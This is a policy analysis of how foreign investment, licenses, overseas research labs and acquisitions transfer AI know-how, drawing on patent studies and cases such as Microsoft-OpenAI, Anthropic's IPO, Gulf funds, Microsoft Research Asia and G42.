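The best evidence on foreign shareholders predates the AI boom. Akcigit and colleagues linked a country's first investment in an American start-up to relative rises of 17 percent in patents and 31 percent in citations. *Fencing off Silicon Valley* (Akcigit, Ates and colleagues, 2020) describes the method behind these figures. The corporate investors in its sample bought into 3,560 start-ups, of which 1,842 obtained at least one patent. Japanese companies supplied a quarter of the money and German companies an eighth, while China's share was still small.

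For each technology class in which a country invested, they looked for a control class in which it never invested but had been equally active. They compared the two classes in each of the five years before the investment and added up the differences:

distance = Σ [(ln P₁ − ln P₂)² + (ln C₁ − ln C₂)²]

P is the number of patents the country applied for in a class that year, C is the number of citations it made to patents in that class, and the subscripts mark the two classes. The class with the smallest distance became the control. They then estimated:

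ln(1 + y) = β₁ × After + β₂ × (After × Invested) + fixed effects + ε

y is the yearly number of patents or citations. After is 1 from the year of the investment onward, and Invested is 1 for the class that received the money. The fixed effects control for permanent differences between classes and anything that affected all classes in the same year. β₂ measures the extra growth that followed the investment. If both classes start at 100 patents a year and the control class grows to 110, an effect of 17 percent means the invested class grows to about 129.

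The result depends somewhat on the method of assigning start-ups to classes. Across six versions of the test, the effect on patents ranged from 12 to 20 percent and the effect on citations from 25 to 38 percent. Both effects remained when Akcigit and colleagues changed the control to the same class in a similar country that had not invested.

The effect is modest in absolute terms. The average country applied for about 51 patents a year in the class before investing and gained about 5 a year relative to the control. That 9 percent gain is roughly half the headline figure, probably because the regression gives a country with three patents in a class as much weight as one with three hundred.

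Companies tended to invest in technologies where their country was behind the United States. Akcigit and colleagues measured a country's relative knowledge of a technology class as its share of the patents that it and the United States had obtained in that class. When this share was 10 percentage points higher, the chance that the country's companies invested in the class in a given year was about 1 percentage point lower. The companies may have wanted to learn, but the pattern could also arise because companies often buy abroad what they cannot find at home.

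The effects were two to three times larger for Chinese investors, though the sample contains few Chinese investments and most are recent. They were also larger in classes that rely more on basic research, which Akcigit and colleagues identified by how often patents cite academic papers, and in classes that contain patents under a government secrecy order. Outsiders have more trouble catching up alone in such fields, so seeing a start-up's work should help them more there. The same may be true of training large models.

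These results are correlations. Some studies of venture capital estimate causal effects by using an outside event, such as a pension reform, that changes the supply of money for reasons unrelated to technology. Akcigit and colleagues consider such an event extremely hard to find for foreign corporate investors.

The American side gained as well. Start-ups in a class applied for more patents after foreign companies invested more in it, which fits the idea that the money paid for work no American investor would fund. Kateeva, which made equipment for producing display screens, shows both the benefit and the danger. Its American backers lost patience around 2013, and in 2016 it raised $88 million, mostly from Chinese investors, two of which were also its customers. In late 2019 it borrowed $15 million from a Chinese finance firm to avoid bankruptcy. The loan shifted control of the board to Chinese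 investors, which a review of only the 2016 share purchase would have missed.

The investment database behind the study records dates, names and amounts, but not the rights attached to each stake. An investor with a board observer counts the same as one that only received annual accounts. The 17 percent is therefore an average over an unknown mix of contracts. It also covers only companies that invest through their own venture arms, and these companies have engineers who can use what they learn. A sovereign wealth fund without a laboratory should learn less.

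### When deterring investors pays off

*Fencing off Silicon Valley* also models what a government should do about such investors. In the model, two countries compete in every industry, each with one established firm. An American start-up has a better technology and needs money. With some probability it finds the money at home. If it doesn't, the foreign firm that trails in that industry can fund it, and if that firm finds the price too high, nobody develops the idea.

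In the model of Akcigit and colleagues, a foreign firm that invests in a start-up helps to create a stronger rival, so it falls one step further behind at first. In return, it learns faster and collects half of the start-up's profits, a share they assume for lack of data. They set the speed of learning from their patent results. Without a stake, the foreign firm gets a new technology from the leader every two years on average. A stake raises that rate by 10 percent, so the technology arrives about two months sooner.

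The United States gains a company that would not otherwise exist, and it loses some profit and some of its lead. It also bears a security cost:

cost = χ × Ω² × Y

Y is national output, Ω is the share of foreign firms that hold stakes in American ones, and χ sets the size of the threat. Because Ω is squared, doubling it quadruples the threat. The start-ups ignore this threat, just as companies that enter joint ventures ignore the sales their rivals will lose.

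The true value of χ is unknown, so Akcigit and colleagues chose one that makes the cost match US spending on nuclear weapons in the five decades after the Second World War, about 1.6 percent of output. With that value, the best policy is to lower barriers to foreign investors by 52 percent. Raising them becomes the best policy when the cost reaches 2.3 percent of output, which matches a broader count of nuclear spending. They consider this a very high threshold and warn that raising barriers "should not be undertaken casually." In four more runs with different assumptions about profit shares and the speed of learning, the best policy was still to lower barriers, but by very different amounts.

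Deterrence can therefore be optimal in the model, but only if the threat is about as expensive as a nuclear arms race. Some people would say frontier AI poses a threat that expensive, and they could accept the model and still want higher barriers.

Two of its assumptions fit frontier AI badly. One is that foreign money is beneficial only because some start-ups cannot raise enough at home. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 and another $81.3 billion when it went public in November. A company with that many willing investors could probably replace most of its foreign ones, which would shrink the benefit of foreign money and strengthen the case for barriers.

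The model also assumes that foreign investors always learn from the companies they invest in. The government in the model can make investment more expensive, but it cannot allow the investment while refusing the investor an observer seat. Real governments and companies can do this, and where they do, the argument for keeping investors out is much weaker.

### From patents to months

Patents are a poor measure of what an investor learns about AI because leading labs keep their most valuable methods secret. Patenting a training method would make it public, and the owner could hardly prove that a rival had used it, since labs train their models in private. Patent records also do not cover model weights or compute.

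Citations also mark the boundary between one patent's claims and another's, so a company that has just examined a start-up before investing has a legal reason to cite its patents, whether or not it learned anything useful. And because the data are yearly, they are too coarse to detect a change in a seven-month lag.

Akcigit and colleagues anticipate part of this criticism. They reply that companies have a reason to patent many sensitive technologies because these also have civilian uses, and that software patents have become ubiquitous. This defense is fair for robotics or sensors but less convincing for language models, because patent data poorly capture how quickly Chinese labs have followed American ones.

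These effects can still be roughly converted into months. If a stake speeds up a follower's learning by 10 percent, the rate in the model, a seven-month lag shrinks to 7 / 1.1, or 6.4 months, a saving of almost three weeks. The headline effect of 17 percent saves one month. Effects two to three times as large, like those for Chinese investors, save 1.2 to 2.4 months. For a technology company that gets some view into a frontier lab but no license, a starting range of zero to two and a half months seems reasonable, with a central estimate of one month. A specific right, such as a seat from which the investor hears research plans, can justify a higher estimate.

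### The license that came with Microsoft's stake

Microsoft's investment in OpenAI is the best-documented case of an investor receiving a company's technology along with a minority stake, and a foreign investor could sign a contract with the same terms.

Microsoft (2025) said in January 2025 that it had rights to use OpenAI's intellectual property, "inclusive of model and infrastructure," in products such as its Copilot assistant. The contract then ran through 2030. In October 2025, the companies extended the license to 2032. By then, Microsoft's stake had fallen from 32.5 percent to about 27 percent as new investors joined.

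Microsoft's temporary rights to OpenAI's research under the October 2025 terms covered models that OpenAI builds only for internal use. A follower with such rights could avoid both the hidden lead of two to four months and the public lag.

When OpenAI announced a partnership with Amazon, Microsoft stressed that its license to OpenAI's models was still exclusive. The April 2026 amendment ended that exclusivity, so OpenAI's contract with Microsoft no longer prevents it from licensing the same models to others, including foreign companies.

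Such a license would let a foreign holder with enough chips avoid the entire lag on every release until the license expired. The lag is about seven months on the current baseline. Avoiding it would save far more time than any plausible spillover from an observer seat, and the holder would not need to learn how OpenAI trained the model.

It is harder to tell how much the license helped Microsoft build its own models. The October 2025 agreement allowed Microsoft to pursue artificial general intelligence independently, which suggests that the earlier contract had restricted it. Sweezy (2026) reported in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* that Microsoft had launched in-house frontier models by June 2026. Microsoft also had its own researchers and vast data centers, so the timing can't show how much OpenAI's technology contributed.

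The same agreement limits the computing power Microsoft could use if it developed artificial general intelligence with OpenAI's technology before an expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had achieved it. The limit was far above the size of the systems that trained the leading models of 2025, so it did not constrain Microsoft at the time. A regulator could ask for a similar but lower limit, which would let a foreign licensee run and adapt a model but not use it to train a competitor.

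### Votes and cloud contracts at Anthropic

When Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, Amazon held 14.6 percent of the company and Google held 13.4 percent, according to Lichtenberg (2026), *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*. Together they own about as much of Anthropic as Microsoft owned of OpenAI, but the published rights are very different. Amazon's and Google's shares carry no votes.

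According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, strategic business partners mainly hold non-voting stock. If they sell to an unrelated buyer, the shares generally convert to ordinary voting stock, so a foreign fund that bought Amazon's shares would gain votes that Amazon never had. Those votes would give the fund little influence, because a company organized by the seven founders holds 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial interest in Anthropic elects most of the board.

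Amazon and Google learn more from their business with Anthropic than from their shares, and selling the shares would not end that business. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, and both companies resell its Claude models to their own cloud customers. Lichtenberg reports Anthropic's warning that cloud providers may gain insight into its operations and use it in competing products. A provider that knows how many chips Anthropic is using could, for example, guess when a big training run has started. Anthropic's weights also have to be on the machines that run its models, many of which belong to Amazon and Google.

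The contracts are only partly public. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reviews the filing's 33 exhibits, which include an investors' rights agreement and financing contracts with Amazon and Google. Anthropic blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements, such as chip prices and the revenue targets that release Google's money. Neither Rijo nor Lichtenberg mentions a license to Anthropic's weights or training methods. Securities rules let a company hide terms only if they are not material, and such a license to a direct competitor would surely be material. A license is therefore unlikely, though the public record doesn't rule one out.

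### Gulf money in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI

The most prominent Gulf investor is MGX, a fund set up by the Abu Dhabi state fund Mubadala and the emirate's AI conglomerate G42, in which Microsoft owns a stake. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, chairs MGX. The fund owns shares in all three companies, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). It co-led Anthropic's February 2026 funding round, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026), and joined the company's $65 billion round in May. The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) has invested in Anthropic and xAI.

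Humain, the Saudi AI company, put $3 billion into xAI's $20 billion round in February 2026. *The Gulf states are betting big on AI* (Hancock, 2026) reports that Humain called itself a "significant" minority shareholder and that its holding became SpaceX shares after xAI and SpaceX merged.

| Investor | Company | Stake | Published rights | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (US) | OpenAI | About 27%, October 2025 | License to models and products through 2032 | OpenAI |
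| Amazon (US) | Anthropic | 14.6% | Shares without votes | Lichtenberg |
| Google (US) | Anthropic | 13.4% | Shares without votes | Lichtenberg |
| MGX (UAE) | Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI | Not reported | None reported | Semafor |
| QIA (Qatar) | Anthropic, xAI | Not reported | None reported | Semafor |
| Humain (Saudi Arabia) | xAI, now SpaceX | $3 billion | None reported | Hancock |

The lack of reported special rights is weak evidence that the Gulf investors have none, because private companies seldom publish what they promise a particular shareholder. A fund that co-leads a round is also in a better position to ask for information than one that only takes part. CFIUS, the committee that screens foreign investment in the United States, can demand the contracts, but outsiders cannot.

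American start-ups have a standard way to deny foreign investors the rights that can bring a stake under government review. The National Venture Capital Association's *Model IRA* (2025), a template investors' rights agreement, defines these as "DPA Triggering Rights." The term covers control of the company and the information and board rights that American law on inbound investment singles out. The parties can use it to withhold these rights from a foreign investor in one sentence. Nobody has reported whether Anthropic, OpenAI or xAI did so with the Gulf funds.

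#### The case for worry

According to Semafor, Anthropic initially ruled out money from the region on national security and moral grounds, then changed its mind. As far as anyone has reported, it had no new evidence that the security risk had disappeared, but it needed a great deal of money for compute.

MGX's position is unusual, even without any known special rights, because it owns part of three direct rivals and its chair is an official responsible for his country's security. If MGX had technical briefings from each company, it could compare unreleased results that the companies hide from one another. Unlike a pure investment fund, its co-founder G42 could use this information.

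Influence may be a more realistic concern than leakage. A fund that can supply billions for the next round can influence where a company builds without having a vote. G42 is building a five-gigawatt data center campus in Abu Dhabi with partners that include OpenAI, and Hancock reports that the first shipment of Nvidia chips for it arrived in May 2026. The Emirates get that compute through construction and supply contracts, which a review of MGX's shareholdings would not cover. The same state backs both the share purchases and the campus, but no public evidence shows that the purchases helped to win the project.

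#### The case that the money buys exposure

The opposing argument is that Gulf states are investing in AI for profit, as ordinary investors do. Saudi Arabia wants AI to supply 12 percent of its economic output by 2030, and the Emirates want 40 percent by 2031. Oil states have an obvious reason to own part of whatever may replace oil as a source of income. Their funds have also sought returns from companies with little technology to take. Saudi and Abu Dhabi funds invested in SoftBank's first Vision Fund, which lost heavily on the office-rental company WeWork.

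The stakes are probably small as well. In the May round, which valued Anthropic at $965 billion, investors paid $65 billion for less than 7 percent of the company, and MGX bought only part of that. An investor with a fraction of a percent has little leverage to demand a look at the training code. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, goes further, calling the Gulf's eagerness to build AI infrastructure "an external accelerator" for the United States.

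His point implies that foreign investment can lengthen the lag. Anthropic was spending at least $1.25 billion a month on compute, according to Semafor, and said it would use the new money to expand its computing capacity. Foreign capital that pays for a frontier lab's chips moves the frontier forward. If the investor learns nothing in return, its home country ends up further behind in capability, though richer if the shares do well.

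On the published evidence, the exposure argument better explains QIA's purchases and MGX's shareholdings considered alone. Humain is a closer call because it is an AI company with its own engineers, so it resembles the corporate investors in the patent study more than a sovereign fund does. An analyst should start the know-how estimate at zero for a Gulf fund and at about one month for Humain. A single clause about technical information would justify raising either estimate, but the size of the stake would not.

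## Investment and research labs sent to countries behind the frontier

Gulf investors buy into American labs, but investors from frontier countries also back start-ups, open research labs and buy stakes in AI companies in countries behind the frontier. The recipients get capital and whatever the investor is willing to teach. American companies and funds have done all of this in China and the United Arab Emirates, where the money has generally been easier to replace than the training and the chips.

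### American money in Chinese start-ups

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) used the start-up database Crunchbase to count American investments in Chinese AI companies from 2015 to 2021. It found that 167 American investors took part in 401 deals with 251 companies. Those deals were 17 percent of investment deals in Chinese AI companies in that period but raised $40.2 billion, 37 percent of the total raised.

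Nobody knows how much of the $40.2 billion was American, because if one American fund and four Chinese funds share a $100 million round, the total includes the whole $100 million. A later count in the Center for a New American Security's *A Call for Overdue Action to Rein In Outbound Investment* (2023) covers two more years and nearly twice as many deals (760), yet its total is $40.29 billion. The extra 359 deals can hardly have brought in only $90 million, so the two totals probably don't measure the same thing.

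Ninety-one percent of the American deals were with companies at the venture stage, when a young company needs more than money. CSET lists mentoring, name recognition and contacts among the benefits of such deals. According to KrASIA's *China AI startups draw early funding from U.S. investors*, American backing serves as an endorsement that attracts further investors from China and abroad. CIO's *US Venture Capital Firms’ China Investments Scrutinized by Congress* reports that a congressional investigation found American venture firms had also given Chinese companies expertise.

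These benefits are plausible, but nobody has measured them. They also have little to do with training know-how, since most venture investors have never trained a large model, and advice on hiring or pitching to customers will not teach a start-up to do it. An investor who also sits on the board of an American lab would be a more serious concern, because a competent start-up can immediately use news of a leading lab's research plans.

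### Whether Chinese investors could have paid instead

CSET calls Chinese investors dominant. Among deals with no American investors, those with only Chinese investors made up 92 percent of the deals and 71 percent of the money. Applied to the overall totals, these shares put purely Chinese rounds at about three-quarters of all deals but only 45 percent of the money. The full Chinese share was higher, since Chinese investors also joined mixed rounds.

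Rounds with an American investor averaged $100 million, compared with $37 million for the rest. Having an American investor may have attracted larger sums, or Americans may have chosen companies that could have raised a lot anyway. CSET's data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Events after American investors withdrew are better evidence. The large American venture firms Sequoia and GGV split off their Chinese arms in 2023, and US outbound investment rules have applied since January 2025. Some American money still got through, such as the venture firm Benchmark's stake in Manus. Lazarus (2026) reports in *DeepSeek and China’s AI boom are increasingly powered by state money* that in late April 2026 Beijing told Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance not to accept American capital without its clearance.

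Chinese AI companies raised $23.3 billion in 2021, the peak year, and have raised $10 billion to $11 billion a year since 2024. So Chinese investors did not fully replace the money that left. But most of the drop came before the American rules took effect, and 2021 was an exceptional year for start-up funding everywhere.

China's strongest AI labs raised money at home. State-linked investors took part in fewer than 10 Chinese AI deals a year before 2018 and in more than 140 in 2025. Moonshot raised $700 million in January 2026, and StepFun reportedly raised $717 million. DeepSeek, which matched OpenAI's first reasoning model four months after its release, had no outside investors until 2026. Its founder, a hedge fund billionaire, had refused them for years. The company's first outside round was reportedly expected to raise up to $7.35 billion, led by the state fund that finances China's chipmakers.

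DeepSeek's record is the best argument that American capital was replaceable. The labs that now determine how far China trails the frontier also benefited little from the investments CSET counted, since DeepSeek and Moonshot were both founded in 2023, after those investments were made.

Replaceability is a good assumption for a $5 million seed round but a doubtful one for a $5 billion round. Anthropic's $65 billion round in May 2026 was about six times what all Chinese AI companies raise in a year, although large companies such as Alibaba can also pay for AI out of their profits. Even $7.35 billion would cover less than six months of Anthropic's compute spending at its May 2026 rate. A Chinese lab with full access to American investors could probably raise far more than it can at home, and it could rent more chips wherever export rules allowed.

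An ordinary venture investment saves a company at most the time it would need to find another investor. If a Chinese fund would have invested the same amount two months later, the American money saved the company at most two months, and less if the company still had cash. The starting assumption should be that the investor's advice saves no time, unless the investor has trained models or knows a frontier lab's plans.

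### Microsoft's lab in Beijing

A research lab abroad is the closest AI equivalent of a foreign-owned factory, but it produces almost only knowledge and trained people, some of whom later leave for local firms.

Heston and Zwetsloot (2020), in *Mapping U.S. Multinationals’ Global AI R&D Activity*, found 62 AI labs belonging to Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft in October 2019. Of these, 68 percent were outside the United States, including 10 percent in China. But 68 percent of AI employees at six large American companies worked in the United States, according to LinkedIn profiles, which undercount people in China.

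Companies opened labs abroad mainly to get access to talent. About 85 percent of the labs in North America and Europe did some basic research, while most labs in countries such as India and Israel concentrated on applied research or product development. A host country's gain therefore depends on the kind of work its labs do as well as on how many it has.

Microsoft Research Asia, which Microsoft founded in Beijing in 1998, is the most influential of these labs. By 2019 its former staff included Alibaba's chief technology officer, Baidu's president and the founders of several AI start-ups worth over $1 billion, according to *Who Benefits From American AI Research in China?* (2019) by MacroPolo, a think tank that studied China's economy. The head of the state-controlled Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, who had also worked at Facebook, is another former employee, according to the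 Washington Times (2025).

MacroPolo traced what happened to one of the lab's discoveries and the people behind it. In 2015 four of its researchers published ResNet, a method for training neural networks with far more layers than before. Each group of layers learns a correction to its input, which is easier than learning a whole new output. By July 2019 the paper had 25,256 citations, more than any other paper in any field from the same five years. All four authors had studied at universities in mainland China or Hong Kong, and all four left Microsoft:

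- Kaiming He, the lead author, joined Facebook in California in 2016.
- Xiangyu Zhang and Jian Sun joined Megvii, a Chinese image-recognition company that the United States later blacklisted over surveillance in Xinjiang.
- Shaoqing Ren co-founded Momenta, a Beijing company that develops self-driving cars.

Microsoft published the method, which made it available to everyone at once, and competitors quickly adopted it. The skills spread less evenly, since three of the four people went to Chinese companies.

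Four famous people are a poor sample. The lab's doctoral fellows, students at Chinese universities whose research Microsoft funded, are a slightly broader one. MacroPolo's *The Talent* reports that nearly half of the 2009 and 2010 fellows later worked overseas. The lab was therefore a route out of China as well as a source of staff for Chinese companies, and some of the people it trained strengthened American companies.

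It is harder to say how China's AI industry would have developed without the lab. MacroPolo argues that it would have developed significantly later if Microsoft had never founded the lab, but does not estimate the delay in years. It is much less clear what would have changed if Microsoft had closed the lab in 2012, when it had already done much of its work training researchers. The ResNet researchers might have moved to Microsoft's headquarters near Seattle, or they might have joined Baidu, which opened its own deep learning institute in 2013.

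Microsoft has since had to decide whether to keep the lab in China. In June 2023 it was seeking visas to move some of the lab's best AI researchers to Vancouver, a move that could affect 20 to 40 people, according to Zhao's *Microsoft plans to move top AI experts from China to Canada*, which summarizes a Financial Times report. Many engineers did not want to go. China Money Network's *Microsoft’s Strategic Dilemma in China Amid AI Innovations* (2026) reports that Microsoft struggled to stop senior engineers from leaving for Chinese universities and technology companies.

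A government that orders a company to close its research lab in a country behind the frontier may speed up the spread it wants to prevent. Staff who would have left one by one over ten years might all join domestic companies within months. Letting the lab stay open but keeping it off the parent company's most sensitive projects could be a better control, if the company enforces the separation.

Microsoft has stayed in China, although it closed at least 15 branch offices and joint ventures there in five years and considered leaving in 2023, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Microsoft retreats in China* (2026). China brought in only 1.5 percent of its revenue, but Microsoft wanted to keep serving Chinese companies that operate abroad and to have access to Chinese engineers. It has also opened a sister lab in Singapore, which worked with government, universities and industry in its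 first year, according to Microsoft Research's *Singapore lab builds connections, drives frontier research in year one* (2026).

A lab opened today would probably teach its host country less about the frontier than Microsoft's lab did in 2015. At that time, a small team could make a leading discovery, and its employer would let it publish. Local staff now cannot learn to manage large training runs at a lab that has no access to its parent's.

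The benefits also arrive slowly. Seventeen years passed between the founding of the Beijing lab and ResNet, and the car ventures showed no sign of learning in their first five years. An estimate should therefore treat a research lab mainly as a gradual increase in the host country's absorptive capacity, and add months directly only if local staff work on the parent's current models.

### Microsoft's deal with G42

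Microsoft's investment in G42, an AI conglomerate in Abu Dhabi, combined all these routes with a political bargain. G42 had used hardware from Huawei, a Chinese company under American sanctions. After The New York Times reported on G42's ties to China in November 2023, its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said it had to choose between the United States and China: "We cannot work with both sides" (Fortune, 2024).

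In April 2024, Microsoft announced that it would pay $1.5 billion for a minority stake in G42 and that its president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board (Microsoft 2024). G42 agreed to move its data platform and other systems to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. According to GZERO Media, Microsoft in return let G42 sell Microsoft's generative AI services. The companies also backed a $1 billion fund to train developers.

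Both companies signed a binding Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, written in consultation with the American and Emirati governments. It covers cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, technology transfer, data protection and checks on customers' identities. G42 also agreed to remove Chinese technology from its systems. A White House adviser called the deal a positive development because it pushed out Huawei.

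The shares were the smaller part of what followed. In November 2025 Microsoft put its total spending in the Emirates from 2023 through 2029 at $15.2 billion, of which the stake in G42 is a tenth. About two-thirds is for data centers. Sorted by the six parts of capability, the deal and the chip licenses that followed it look like this:

| Part of capability | What reached the Emirates | Who holds it | Source |
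|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $1.5 billion for shares | G42 | Microsoft |
| Compute | Licenses for chips equal to 81,900 Nvidia A100s | Microsoft | Microsoft |
| Compute | License for 35,000 Nvidia GB300s | G42 | Senate Banking Democrats |
| Access to models | Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and open-source developers | Local customers, through Microsoft | Microsoft |
| Skilled people | Nearly 100 engineers and a research lab | Microsoft | Microsoft |
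| Model weights | No transfer to G42 announced | The models' owners | |
| Training know-how | No transfer to G42 announced | The models' owners | |

The table's entry for weights could change. In May 2024 Smith told Reuters that a second phase of the deal might involve exporting model weights, though there was no firm timeline (The Japan Times, 2024). A senior Republican in Congress warned that the transfers could threaten national security. In November 2025 Microsoft described customers using models that run in its own data centers, an arrangement that gives G42 no right to the weights.

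Training know-how is most likely to spread through the research lab, where Microsoft employs specialists in large models and post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a useful assistant. These specialists have already worked with outside researchers to train language models for African languages, including languages of Malawi and Kenya.

#### The chips and the senators' objections

The US government approved the chips in stages. The Biden administration took until December 2024 to clear advanced chips for the partnership because officials feared that the technology would end up in China, according to Axios' *Advanced AI chips cleared for export to UAE under Microsoft deal* (2024). By late 2025 Microsoft had brought the equivalent of 21,500 A100s to the UAE. The A100 is an older Nvidia chip used here as a unit of measurement. In September 2025 the Trump administration let Microsoft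 ship the equivalent of 60,400 more.

Microsoft called the approval of AI chips for the UAE a "first step" toward Emirati companies getting such chips themselves, according to Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access*. Within weeks, on November 19, 2025, the Commerce Department authorized the Emirati company G42 to buy 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. A preliminary agreement from May 2025 had provided for 500,000 advanced chips a year for the Emirates, a fifth of them for G42.

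Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee object to these approvals in their 2026 report, *American National Security for Sale*. They cite a Financial Times story in which American intelligence officials said that China had used technology from G42 to improve its missiles. They also argue that G42 hid its Chinese interests instead of giving them up. G42 sold its holdings in Chinese companies, but Bloomberg reported that the buyer was a fund overseen by Sheikh Tahnoon, who chairs G42. The Democrats also say G42 should not help write the security rules for American chips, which it began doing in February 2026 under a State Department program.

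The report also raises the possibility that the approvals rewarded a private investment. Four days before President Trump's inauguration, a company associated with Tahnoon agreed to buy 49 percent of the Trump family's cryptocurrency business. The timing alone does not prove a link.

These claims come from political opponents of the administration, and outsiders cannot check the intelligence behind the missile story. The point about the Chinese holdings is stronger. Moving them to a fund under the same person changed the legal owner but may have changed little else. A government that makes divestment a condition should name the people barred from controlling the buyer.

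The senators are mostly worried about China, but the deal directly benefits the Emirates, so an analyst needs a separate estimate for each country. The Emirates' gain depends on what they would have had otherwise, which was probably Huawei hardware and downloadable Chinese models. The American deal gave them better chips and closed models instead. China loses a customer and partner in the Gulf, but it may gain access to American technology through G42 if the safeguards fail. Such a leak belongs in a separate scenario, as theft does.

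#### What G42 and its partners can build

G42 was developing models before Microsoft invested. It made Jais, an Arabic language model, with the American chip company Cerebras and Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi. In January 2026 the same three partners released K2 Think V2, a reasoning model with 70 billion parameters (MBZUAI, 2026). They built it on the university's own base model and published everything from the training data to the tests. The Emirates can therefore train a mid-sized model from start to finish without starting from someone else's weights.

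That is still far from the frontier. Kimi K3, which Moonshot published six months later, has forty times as many parameters, although size is only a rough guide to ability. AI CERTs, citing the Financial Times, reports that the whole project needed fewer than 2,000 Nvidia H200 chips. In raw speed, those equal about 6,000 A100s, less than a tenth of what Microsoft has licenses to bring into the country.

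Microsoft is not among the developers of either model. The American partner in both was Cerebras, in which G42 is an investor. CFIUS cleared that investment in March 2025. Judging by the public record, G42 has learned more about building models from working with Cerebras than from Microsoft, which invested in G42. But Cerebras is also a supplier and has reason to help its customers train models, so its help may have had little to do with G42's investment.

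An analyst should start with an estimate of zero months for the know-how G42 gains from Microsoft's stake alone, and raise it only if G42's staff join Microsoft's training work or the second phase gives them model weights. The chips justify a higher estimate. G42's own license covers more than seventeen times as many chips as K2 Think V2 reportedly needed, and each one is faster. If G42 uses a large share of them for training rather than renting them out, its engineers' experience will limit its next model more than its hardware will.

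## Acquisitions of AI companies across borders

Microsoft got a minority stake and a board seat in its deal with G42. Buying a company outright gives an investor the strongest legal claim to its technology. The buyer gets everything the company owns, including source code, model weights, patents and data, and its ownership does not expire as a license can. But employees hold much of the training know-how, and they can resign or keep working in their own country. Their government may even forbid them to join the new owner.

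### Which way technology flows after a takeover

Foreign-owned factories usually outperform domestic ones, but most of the difference exists before the sale, so it doesn't come from technology the buyer brings. *Innovation and Foreign Ownership* (Guadalupe, Kuzmina and Thomas, 2012) followed about 2,800 Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2006, during which foreign companies took over 165 of them. Firms in the top quarter by sales were 14.8 percentage points more likely to be bought than those in the bottom quarter. Accounting for this selection cut the labor productivity advantage of foreign-owned firms to a third of its original size.

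To isolate what changed after a sale, they compared each firm with itself over time. In simplified form:

I = γ × F + firm effect + year effect + ε

I is a running count of the years in which the firm made a given kind of innovation, and F is 1 if foreigners owned at least half of the firm the year before. With firm and year fixed effects, γ measures how much the count rose after a takeover. For process innovation, meaning new machines or new ways of organizing production, γ was between 0.4 and 0.6. It stayed in that range with more weight on domestic firms that resembled takeover targets. The effects on new products and on the adoption of foreign technology were smaller and mostly indistinguishable from zero.

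After a takeover, labor productivity rose 11 percent and sales rose 18 percent. At the conversion rate used earlier, the productivity gain equals about five weeks of algorithmic progress. Some of this gain may not be technology transfer. The firms that innovated most were those that exported through their new parent, and a larger market makes any improvement worth more even if the parent shares no technology. Multinationals buy good factories, though Guadalupe and colleagues point out that they would profit most from buying bad ones if they could transfer their productivity to any factory. This suggests that the target's own ability limits what a buyer can pass on.

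The buyer often learns more than the target. *Cross-border M&As and innovative activity of acquiring and target firms* (Stiebale, 2015) examines buyers and targets in European takeovers, using inventors' home addresses on patents to locate the research. In most estimates, the two firms' combined innovation rose by more than 20 percent within three years. Inventors in the buyer's country produced most of the increase, while innovation in the target's country tended to fall. The shift was larger when the buyer had many more patents than the target before the deal. One of Stiebale's examples is Where2, an Australian company whose mapping software became the basis for Google Maps.

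The targets' sales and productivity still grew, so the typical target got better technology to use but did less of the inventing. Studies that look only at targets have mixed results on whether their research shrinks. A study of Spanish firms that Stiebale cites offers a partial explanation. It found that research spending at the target fell when the buyer came from a more technologically advanced country and rose when the buyer came from a less advanced one.

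Chinese purchases in rich countries are the closest precedent for a follower buying a leader. In *An Event Study of Home and Host Country Patent Generation*, Anderson, Sutherland and Severe studied Chinese companies that bought innovative businesses in the United States, Japan and Europe. The buyers' patent applications in China rose significantly after the purchase, while those of the acquired businesses did not change. Anderson and colleagues cite other research describing "light-touch" ownership, in which the Chinese parent keeps the existing managers and rarely interferes. They suggest that the buyers mainly wanted written technology, such as patents, to use in their home market.

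The rise in patents may have other causes. Research spending at China's large state-backed groups, which made many of these purchases, was growing by more than 35 percent a year between 2002 and 2008, so their patents would probably have increased anyway. Buying a good company also does not guarantee learning. *Chinese and Indian Multinationals* (Amendolagine, Giuliani and colleagues, 2018) examined purchases in Europe and the United States from 2003 to 2011 and found that only buyers with strong knowledge bases and high status became more innovative, no matter how innovative the companies they bought were.

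If AI follows the same pattern, an American lab that buys a start-up in a follower country will probably gain more than that country does, and the country may lose some of its research. A follower that buys a frontier company could gain a lot, but only if it already has capable researchers. Even without them, it could use the company's model weights within days, whereas the patent studies measure learning over years. No company from a follower country has bought a frontier lab, so nobody has been able to test this directly.

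### DeepMind: American owner, British lab

In January 2014, Google paid a reported £400 million for DeepMind, a London lab founded in 2010 by Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. Hassabis wanted the lab to stay in London, Google agreed, and the lab grew there, whereas Stiebale's average result implies that much of its research should have moved to California.

Technology then moved in both directions. DeepMind got compute that it could not have afforded alone. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, ran on Google's own AI chips. The same year, Google used DeepMind's methods to cut the energy used to cool its data centers by up to 40 percent. In April 2023, nine years after buying DeepMind, Google merged its Brain research team into the company and put Hassabis in charge of the combined lab, which develops Gemini, Google's family of frontier models.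 A large part of the staff remained in London.

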